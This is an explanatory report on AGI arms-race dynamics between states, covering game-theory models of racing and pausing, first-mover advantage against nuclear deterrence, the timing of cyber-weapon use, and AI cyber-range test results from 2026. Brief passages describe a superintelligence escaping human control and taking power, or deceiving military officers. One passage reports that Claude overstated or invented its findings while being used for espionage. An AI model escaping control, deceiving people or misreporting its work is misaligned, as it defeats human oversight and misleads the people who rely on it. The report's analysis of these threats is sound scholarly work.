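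Root finds conditions for cooperation only when his model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals. This suggests that a large enough shared danger could restrain rivals. Two other papers published in 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it would.

### The argument that a shared catastrophe deters nobody

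Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are both able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. When the winner takes the whole prize, each state compares these expected payoffs:

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | πV − (1 − π)D − I |
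| Let the rival deploy first | −(1 − π)D |

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both rows, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying first is better than coming second once V exceeds 12.5, but a state that deploys first expects a net gain only if V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 30, for example, a state that deploys first expects to lose 6, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by coming second. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 but moves the upper one to 262.5. Tan concludes that a serious accident would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought.

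He proposes changing the payoffs instead. In the example where D is 100, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would raise the lower threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. He also suggests that whoever deploys an uncertified system should forfeit a deposit, ideally equal to 2D, though he admits that no company or government could afford one large enough to cover a global catastrophe. Both ideas are harder to apply to weapons. States could share the profits from a new drug, but sharing a military advantage equally would eliminate it.

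### The argument that self-interest can favour a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state may choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In their model, pausing means taking maximum precautions, and even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none.

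The table shows the outcome for two equally capable states in a fairly decisive race. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, and here m is 10.

| What the states do | Chance that State 1 wins | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 15% |
| State 1 pauses, State 2 races | 18% | 12% |
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |

Whether a pause makes sense depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it is a stag hunt, in which a state does best to pause only if its rival also pauses. Above 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races.

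These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If luck matters more, with m at 5, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If m stays at 10 but the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. Armstrong's model already includes part of this effect. In that model, enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity and lets the leader take more precautions.

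Unequal states may make different choices. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning, but the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". The leader's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent but improves the laggard's chance of winning, which a government would find hard to defend at home.

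### Why the two papers disagree

Tan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues disagree mainly about whether one state's pause lowers the total risk. In Tan's model it does not, because the rival deploys a system that is just as likely to fail. Roussel and colleagues assume that the paused state might still win, and would then win safely. Between equal rivals, however, this only reduces the risk from 15 to 12 percent, so a catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad as victory is good before it makes sense for one state to pause alone.

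They also make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes it will accelerate because he is describing a race already under way, so his states choose between deploying first and coming second. Roussel and colleagues allow both states to hold back. If Tan's states could do the same, each would get 0 instead of the −6 it expects from deploying in the example above. A state that was sure of its rival's restraint would therefore hold back, even in the suicide region. Similarly, Tan says that monitoring could let the leader take its time if it showed that the rival was far from deployment, but could set off a sprint if both were close.

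Nuclear deterrence illustrates both points. Tan notes that the size of the catastrophe does discourage a nuclear first strike, because waiting preserves the peace as long as the other side waits too. With AGI, he thinks, waiting only lets the rival go first. His conclusion is therefore too strong if rivals can check on each other. If they can't, the model by Roussel and colleagues gives little reason to expect restraint, because a state will race if an equal rival does, unless C is very high or luck plays a large part.

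Tan's argument also changes if one system is safer than the other. A state that believes its own system is safer gains an extra benefit from deploying, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and D is 100, the extra benefit is 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy however small the prize. A state that thought its rival more careful would likewise have a reason to let the rival win, but few governments believe this of their enemies.

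Neither paper fits biological weapons very well, because both assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a laboratory can leak whether or not its government is ahead. If two weapons programmes each had an independent 10 percent chance of a catastrophic leak, closing one would reduce the combined risk from 19 to 10 percent. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Each state's precautions then protect everyone, so each is tempted to rely on the other's.

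### What nobody has measured

None of these models measures how much speed a state gains by giving up a given amount of safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed rate of exchange. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such surveys cannot show how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove. The assumption that a paused programme would carry no risk is also optimistic.

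The beliefs of American and Chinese leaders are just as uncertain. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity, and the safety-reporting order that Trump later cancelled. This evidence doesn't show how Xi Jinping or Trump would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the other. A model that treats each country as a single rational player also leaves out both leaders' domestic rivals and short-term interests.

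Brundage's comparison of testing times comes closest to measuring corner-cutting under pressure. But it covers companies competing for customers, and governments developing secret weapons might be more careful or much less careful.

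## First-mover advantage: developing a weapon first and using it first

A state can be the first to have a weapon, the first to use it or the first to deploy it widely, and each brings a different advantage. The formal models, however, treat winning a race as a single prize.

### Three kinds of advantage

The six months that State A has over State B in the invented example are a development lead.

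A first-use advantage is the extra gain, or the smaller loss, from striking before the other side does. State A's lead in developing a weapon does not automatically give it this advantage. State B cannot attack with an unfinished system, so A may lose little by waiting, although a cyber capability can stop working if the target repairs its networks. Once B finishes its own system, A's lead ends, but the advantage of striking first could grow. If each system could disable the other, the state that struck first would disable its rival's weapon and keep its own.

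Even a large first-use advantage does not make a war worth fighting. Suppose A would lose 60 units in a cyber war if B struck first and 40 if A did. A would lose 20 fewer units by striking first, but it would lose nothing if neither side attacked.

A state gains an adoption advantage by putting a technology into wide use before its rivals, whoever invented it. If A keeps its system in one secret unit while B trains thousands of people to use a later copy, B could be ahead in military use despite being behind in research. Mitre told the Senate that, judging by the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. Azerbaijan did not invent military drones, but Fearon notes that adopting them early helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

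Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. They would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than attack them, since stopping the research would defeat their purpose.

### The argument for decisive strategic advantage

Some writers think that a development lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage, enough for one state to dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues cite two well-known works that make this case: *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position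 of strength.

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd are more cautious in the 2025 paper on which Mitre based his testimony. They name five problems that AGI might cause: the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon", such as the disabling cyberattack that Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike"; a broader shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI; help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons; AI systems that act on their own; and instability caused by the race itself.

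To get from a lead in AI to domination, four things have to be true:

1. The leading AI system gives its owner a powerful new weapon.
2. The owner can field the weapon before rivals catch up.
3. Rivals cannot counter it, even by threatening nuclear retaliation.
4. The lead lasts long enough for the owner to secure its position.

The conclusion is less certain than any one of these premises. If each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 66 percent. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating pace, would make every premise more likely, so people who expect one have reason to choose the higher numbers.

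The argument also depends on the state controlling its own AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power, and then neither state would have won. Fearon adds that if AI really conferred godlike powers, people could not safely trust even their own government with them, and racing to get them would make little sense.

### Whether AI would produce a new weapon

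Mueller sorts enthusiasts' predictions about AGI into four groups: irresistible military and cyber power, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These opinions give some support to the enthusiasts' general idea, but they concern something that has never happened, and faster progress in general need not produce any particular weapon.

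The case is strongest for narrow technical problems. Fearon points out that machine learning has made great advances in well-defined tasks such as chess, image recognition and predicting how proteins fold. Finding a flaw in software is similar, because a developer can check at once whether the flaw is real. Disabling an entire country's cyber defences is a much larger task, and the attacker cannot see most of what it would have to defeat.

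A new weapon is only one way AGI could make a state more powerful. CNAS also lists economic growth, influence over the world's information, and the political consequences of both. These could matter more than any weapon in the long run, but they would probably take longer to develop, which would give rivals time to respond.

### Getting from the laboratory to the armed forces

A weapon design becomes a military capability only after manufacturing, testing, procurement and training. Fearon imagines an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to build the factories and organise production, and the armed forces would have to put the drones into service. Both stages would involve thousands of small decisions. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces.

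A state can therefore lead in the laboratory without leading in the field. If A makes a breakthrough L months before B, and the two states need a and b months respectively to field the resulting weapon, then A's forces have it first by

L + b − a months.

A might develop a weapon six months before B but need 12 months to field it. If B needed eight months to field its version, A would still be first by two months, but if B needed only five, B would be first by a month. B could shorten its delay by learning from A's mistakes or by buying equipment that A's officials were still debating.

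Cyber weapons avoid some of these delays because they need no production line. A's engineers would still have to adapt the system to particular targets and test it on a model of B's networks, and that model might be wrong in important ways. Commanders would need trained staff and rules on who could authorise an attack. These steps might take weeks instead of years, so the second premise is more plausible for a cyber weapon than for drones or a biological weapon.

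AGI might also speed up the fielding of weapons by designing factories or managing procurement. Fearon doubts that it could remove the main obstacle, which is that people and organisations want different things and keep information to themselves. He cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is less of an obstacle than he implies, because governments regularly field weapons using imperfect methods, and in an emergency a leader can overrule the objectors. He is more persuasive in his broader point that the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry more efficient, and that this depends heavily on how well the country is governed.

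### Why nuclear weapons are hard to overcome

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues mainly against the third premise. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state with a large economy could build a large army and overrun a weak neighbour. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make it give up its nuclear programme.

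Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can usually throw the weaker. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher even if it is losing on the battlefield. Better drones or a larger economy would not let a state stop its rival from bidding. To do that, it would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence.

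An attacker attempting a disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned. Suppose, to simplify, that success depended on 1,000 independent steps all succeeding. If each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, the strike would succeed 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, it would succeed 90 percent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing cities.

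The attacker would also struggle to find out which of these figures was right. Engineers can improve an air traffic control system by watching it work every day, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike against a real opponent. Fearon accepts that AGI might build better simulations, but they would rest on so many assumptions that it would be hard to tell whether their forecasts were more accurate or just misleading.

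Randomisation also makes prediction difficult. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the result in advance, because the information needed is not available. B could choose the routes of its submarines or mobile launchers in the same way. Fearon acknowledges that an enemy might still discover the choice once the general sends out orders.

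Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which makes the stronger claim that finding every weapon may be beyond any computer, even a quantum computer. The attacker would have to combine readings from a vast number of sensors into one reliable picture, and Geist argues that the defender can make this harder by adding decoys. His argument relies on theoretical computer science, where proofs that a problem is too hard for computers usually rule out only a method that works in every case. An attacker might still find one that works in most cases, though that may not be enough against nuclear weapons.

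State A might use its cyber system to cut state B's leaders off from their nuclear forces instead of destroying the weapons. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so A would have to follow up with missiles or overthrow B's government before the networks recovered. B could reduce the danger by isolating its most sensitive systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would not solve A's problem either, because it would leave B's nuclear missiles intact even if it prevented all retaliation in cyberspace.

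Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a successful first strike, because the attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. He suggests that a state facing an excellent missile shield might instead smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory or hide them under the sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

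These countermeasures would be dangerous. A weapon hidden abroad or on the seabed is harder for its own government to supervise, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be recalled. Fearon recognises that trying to restore a secure second strike could bring new risks as well as high costs. The third premise may therefore be false, and trying to make it true may still cause a great deal of harm.

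### What a first mover could still gain

States without nuclear weapons lack the protection they provide, and even nuclear states get less protection for their minor interests. Fearon accepts that AGI could help its owner take territory from a non-nuclear state, or territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. He mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If one side could disrupt its enemy's command networks while clearing intruders out of its own, its conventional forces would become much stronger, at least for a while.

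He is less worried about what would happen if both sides had AGI. Attacking troops have to cross open ground, so better surveillance and targeting would probably help the defender more. Neither side could rule out that the other had broken into its systems, which might make both more reluctant to start a complicated operation.

Some attacks are also too small to justify nuclear retaliation. Mueller is certain that a threshold for retaliation exists, though nobody can say in advance exactly where it lies. State A might switch off part of B's power grid for a day, or threaten to do so during a trade dispute, and B's nuclear weapons would be of little help. A could gain something valuable this way without coming close to dominating B.

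### Whether known limits apply to superintelligence

A superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power by a method that no human strategist has imagined. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because people cannot conceive of it, though something hard to conceive of may still be likely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

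Fearon anticipates part of this objection. He calls the practice of granting AGI any power that physics allows "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. In one exchange, he proposes isolated networks as a defense against hacking, and the reply is that AGI could brainwash the people who run them. He admits he has no answer to that, but adds that a machine able to control people's minds would create worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

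Some of the limits on AI that Fearon describes are firmer than others. No machine can predict a coin toss without the necessary information. But his doubts about missile defence rest on current engineering knowledge, which a superintelligence might improve on. It might also avoid having to search the oceans for submarines by persuading or deceiving the officers who give them orders. Fearon's argument is convincing for AI at or somewhat above human ability, but much less so for a system far beyond it.

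But the possibility of an unknown method is a poor basis for starting a war. A's leaders would have to trust an AI system's prediction that an attack would work, without being able to test the attack or fully understand it. If the prediction was wrong, they could lose their largest cities. Most leaders would probably want stronger evidence, but B's leaders could not be certain that A's would.

### How long a lead lasts

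A temporary lead results in domination only if the leading state uses it to prevent rivals from catching up. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without suffering unacceptable harm. The shorter the lead, the less time the leading state has to do either.

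Espionage could make any first-mover advantage short-lived, according to analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first, and Beijing presumably has similar ideas. A state that stole the finished model would avoid the cost of training it, but would still need enough computing power to run it on a useful scale.

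Rivals can also catch up by legitimate means. Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to be fairly visible, because private companies make most of them and have commercial reasons to publicise them. They also think export controls have failed to stop China moving towards rough parity with the United States.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, trail the best "closed" models, which companies keep to themselves. On its general capability index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap of eight points. The gap is larger in cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is close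 to A's lead in the invented example.

These figures do not directly measure the gap between the United States and China, since some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed. Comparing individual models gives a rough estimate. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out in November 2025, which suggests a lag of at least five months. But Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models overlap, so this comparison is uncertain.

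The gap between secret programmes could be quite different from the gap on public tests. A company may have a stronger model in its laboratory than the one it sells, and a government may have tools that never appear in a public test. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests, which would make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

A lead of a few months would probably be too short to exploit at today's pace, but it could be much more valuable during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling of AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The follower would be moving faster too and might copy much of the leader's work, but in the meantime it could be exposed to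 weapons it did not understand.

A state with such a lead would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear retaliation. The third premise is therefore the weakest part of the argument when both states have secure nuclear forces, and fast progress alone does not make it stronger. A state without nuclear weapons has more reason to worry about a rival's short lead, because the rival might need only a few weeks to do lasting damage.

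### Acting on an advantage that may not exist

Leaders may not judge these premises correctly. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that deterrence depends less on the actual speed and consequences of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about them. If B's leaders believe that A will soon be able to disarm them, they may consider desperate measures, even if Fearon is right and A could never do it. If A's leaders believe this, they may make demands that B cannot accept.

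Mitre similarly told senators that beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures. All the participants were responding to the same kind of scenario, so their different assumptions about AGI seem to have affected their recommendations.

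Uncertainty about ordinary military AI may have less effect. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* put 29 experienced national security professionals through a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other did not, but the two groups' initial responses showed no statistically significant difference. Players without the estimate said they wanted to know more about the rival's AI, and they made more use of diplomacy. With so few players, the exercise could easily have missed a modest effect, and the players were not told that the rival was about to acquire a decisive weapon.

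Mueller advises a country that is ahead to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, especially if its rival already feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to calm expectations, because companies and individuals have more influence over them, and many of these attract investment by promising that AGI will change everything.

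## Cyber weapons: when to use a capability that may not last

A lead in developing a weapon usually ends when the rival builds a similar one, but a cyber capability can stop working before then. It relies on a flaw in the target's computers, which the target may find and repair at any time, or remove by accident when it replaces old software. Using the capability makes repair more likely, because an attack alerts the victim and gives its engineers evidence to study. A government with a way into a rival's networks therefore has to decide whether an attack now is worth probably losing that access, given that it might lose the access even if it waits.

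*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) collects some evidence on how long such capabilities last. Attacks using a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, went on for 312 days on average. Over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so an unused flaw could last a long time. Even a month after publication, about 30 percent of flaws remained unrepaired. These figures date from before AI systems could search software for flaws.

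### Axelrod and Iliev's model

In the model, time passes in periods of, say, a year. At the start of each period a government learns the current stakes, s, which measure how much it would gain by using its capability now. It does not know what the stakes will be later, only how likely different values are. Four other quantities affect its choice:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that the capability will still work in the next period if the government does not use it.
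- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the government does use it.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next period is worth today. At 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now.
- Value, V, is what the capability is worth to its owner, counting all future uses.

A government that acts now gains s and keeps a future value of wSV on average. If it waits, it keeps wPV. It should act when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which simplifies to

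s > wV(P − S).

The right-hand side, T, is the future value that the government puts at risk by acting. The stakes have to exceed this threshold.

Suppose the stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, w is 0.9, S is 0.3 and P is 0.9. V depends on the threshold and the threshold depends on V, so the two have to be solved together. A government that follows the rule has

V = wSV + (1 + T²)/2,

where the last term is the average of s or T, whichever is larger. With these numbers, 0.73V equals (1 + T²)/2 and T equals 0.54V. The solution is a threshold of about 0.44 and a value of about 0.82, so the government would act in 56 percent of periods and hold back in the rest.

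Persistence (P) and stealth (S) both make a capability more valuable, but persistence favors waiting and stealth favors early use. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.1, the owner should wait for a 3 or higher. If S is 0.7, it should act on any roll, because it will probably be able to act again. Rare but very high stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six rolls were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with P at 0.8 and S at 0.4 would wait for a roll of at least 4 instead of 3. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, since a rival may be saving its best capabilities for a war.

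Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations but had little stealth, and the company had largely cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran's wish to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. Chinese espionage against American companies, by contrast, continued for years when the stakes were only moderate. Under the model, China may have done this because it expected its capabilities to expire soon or expected many victims not to notice.

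These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Axelrod and Iliev had no independent measurements of how Iranian or Chinese leaders saw the stakes, and almost any decision looks sensible if the analyst can choose the stakes afterwards. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin similarly argue that politicians in a polarised setting treat every situation as high stakes, and that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, whereas the model draws them independently each time. They also object that the model omits the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned of the alleged American bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. They think the model may therefore encourage governments to attack "early and often".

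Paulson and Griffin's alternative subtracts expected losses from expected gains. If both stay constant, the government should use the weapon at once or never, because waiting only gives the weapon time to decay. Waiting makes sense only if circumstances might change. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains rise and fall at random, the best time to attack varied widely. But their simulations picked that time in hindsight, which no government can do. Axelrod and Iliev accept that an attacker should count losses, including the harm from breaking an international norm, but they leave these losses out of their worked examples.

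### How AI changes the threshold

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-days to make governments use them sooner, because the more people search for flaws, the more likely someone is to find a given flaw and sell it to the target. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, especially if defenders use it to check and repair their own software. If AI-driven repair cut P from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example above, the threshold would fall from about 0.44 to about 0.13. The government would then act in 87 percent of periods, and might use the capability in a minor trade dispute instead of keeping it for a serious crisis, as it once would have.

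AI might speed up repair, but it might also help defenders notice attacks, which lowers S, or help attackers find a new flaw when they lose an old one. The table shows the last two effects, keeping w at 0.9. In the last row, a government that loses its capability has an even chance of finding a replacement by the next period, and otherwise loses access for good.

| Situation | P | S | Threshold | Value, V |
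|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Fast repair | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Fast repair and better detection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Fast repair, with replacement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 1.22 |

Better detection reverses part of the fall, because the government loses more by acting. A government that can hope to replace an expired flaw has less reason to fear that a repair will leave it with nothing. In the example, waiting is worth 0.82 with replacement and 0.31 without it. But replacement also means that the government loses less when an attack reveals a flaw. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the threshold falls slightly. AI that finds many flaws might therefore reduce the pressure to launch one desperate attack while making small attacks more common.

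In the basic model, a stronger defence has no effect on how often a government attacks, because halving the gain from today's attack also halves the value of saving the capability for later. A stronger defence could encourage restraint, however, if each attack also brings a fixed loss. Suppose that loss is 0.3, from retaliation and diplomatic damage, whatever the attack achieves. With P at 0.5 and S at 0.3, the government attacks when the stakes exceed about 0.37. If better defences halve the gain from every attack, the threshold rises to about 0.62. Paulson and Griffin are therefore right that the calculation should include losses, since without them the model misses one of the main ways that defence discourages attack.

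Whether repair is getting faster depends on the target. After government tests in late 2026, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to find and fix flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Many are far from being able to do this. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes critical industries, including energy, that still run old systems never meant to connect to the internet. A secret flaw in a well-run defence ministry's systems may now be usable only briefly, while access to a neglected power company could last for years. The pressure to use a capability quickly would then be greatest against the best-defended targets, which often matter most in a war.

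A crisis makes this pressure worse. The stakes rise, and P falls because the target is likely to check its networks and disconnect whatever it can. If a government expects P to drop as low as S, the threshold is zero and the government gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev model only one attacker, but a second would add to the danger because each side might also fear losing its capabilities to the other's attack.

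### What AI systems could do by the end of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures offensive skill on "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI described both networks as small and undefended, and it gave the models initial access.

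AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done so. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

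Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion, although GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, long enough that an alert team might have noticed it. The network had no real users or cloud services, one important protection was switched off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

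Twenty-three successes against the same network show that the models are reliable on that network. A disabling first strike would require success against many different networks, some watched by capable defenders, at almost the same time. The tests also measured whether a model could gain control, which is not the same as causing lasting military damage.

In September 2026, before these results, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's rating of its own product under its own rules is weaker evidence than an outside test, but the company had a commercial reason to choose a lower rating, since a higher one restricts who may use the model.

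Rivals can probably reach similar abilities within months. On The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. Epoch AI measured a similar lag in cyber skills between open and closed models. A state that held back a capability because it expected to keep its lead for years would be making a mistake.

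Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes overstated or invented what it had found. The case doesn't show that AI can disable anything, but as espionage it fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker who expects to go unnoticed has little reason to wait for high stakes.

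UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays an NCSC warning about several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. The attackers relied on old, simple weaknesses, which the tools found much faster than people could. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and ITPro reports that the centre expects Russia, China or other hostile states to be responsible. The forecast comes from an agency whose job includes persuading organisations to spend more on security, but the incidents it had already recorded give the forecast some support.

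### Whether cyber operations coerce or escalate

A state could use a cyber weapon to force a rival to give in, or to disable the rival's forces directly. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would do the second, but a state that carried one out would presumably make demands afterwards. Research on past operations gives little reason to be confident that the rival would give in.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that cyber power is a weak tool of coercion when used alone. A government will make concessions only if it believes the threat. It can dismiss a vague warning as a bluff, but a detailed one may reveal what it needs to repair. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a convincing threat can destroy a capability just as using it can, but without the gain from an attack.

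The record is broadly consistent with this argument. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011. Only 20 pairs had engaged in cyber conflict, and most of the 110 incidents they counted were limited. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), written with Benjamin Jensen, they found that only about one operation in twenty produced a concession. The true rate could be higher, because such data would omit secret successes and concessions that a government made quietly and explained in some other way.

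Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) is more relevant to a disabling strike, because it tests whether cyberattacks affected fighting. It compares the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence in Ukraine, where both sides used hackers extensively after 2014, and adds data from Syria's civil war. Cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in either place. Hackers in Ukraine struggled even to respond to battlefield events.

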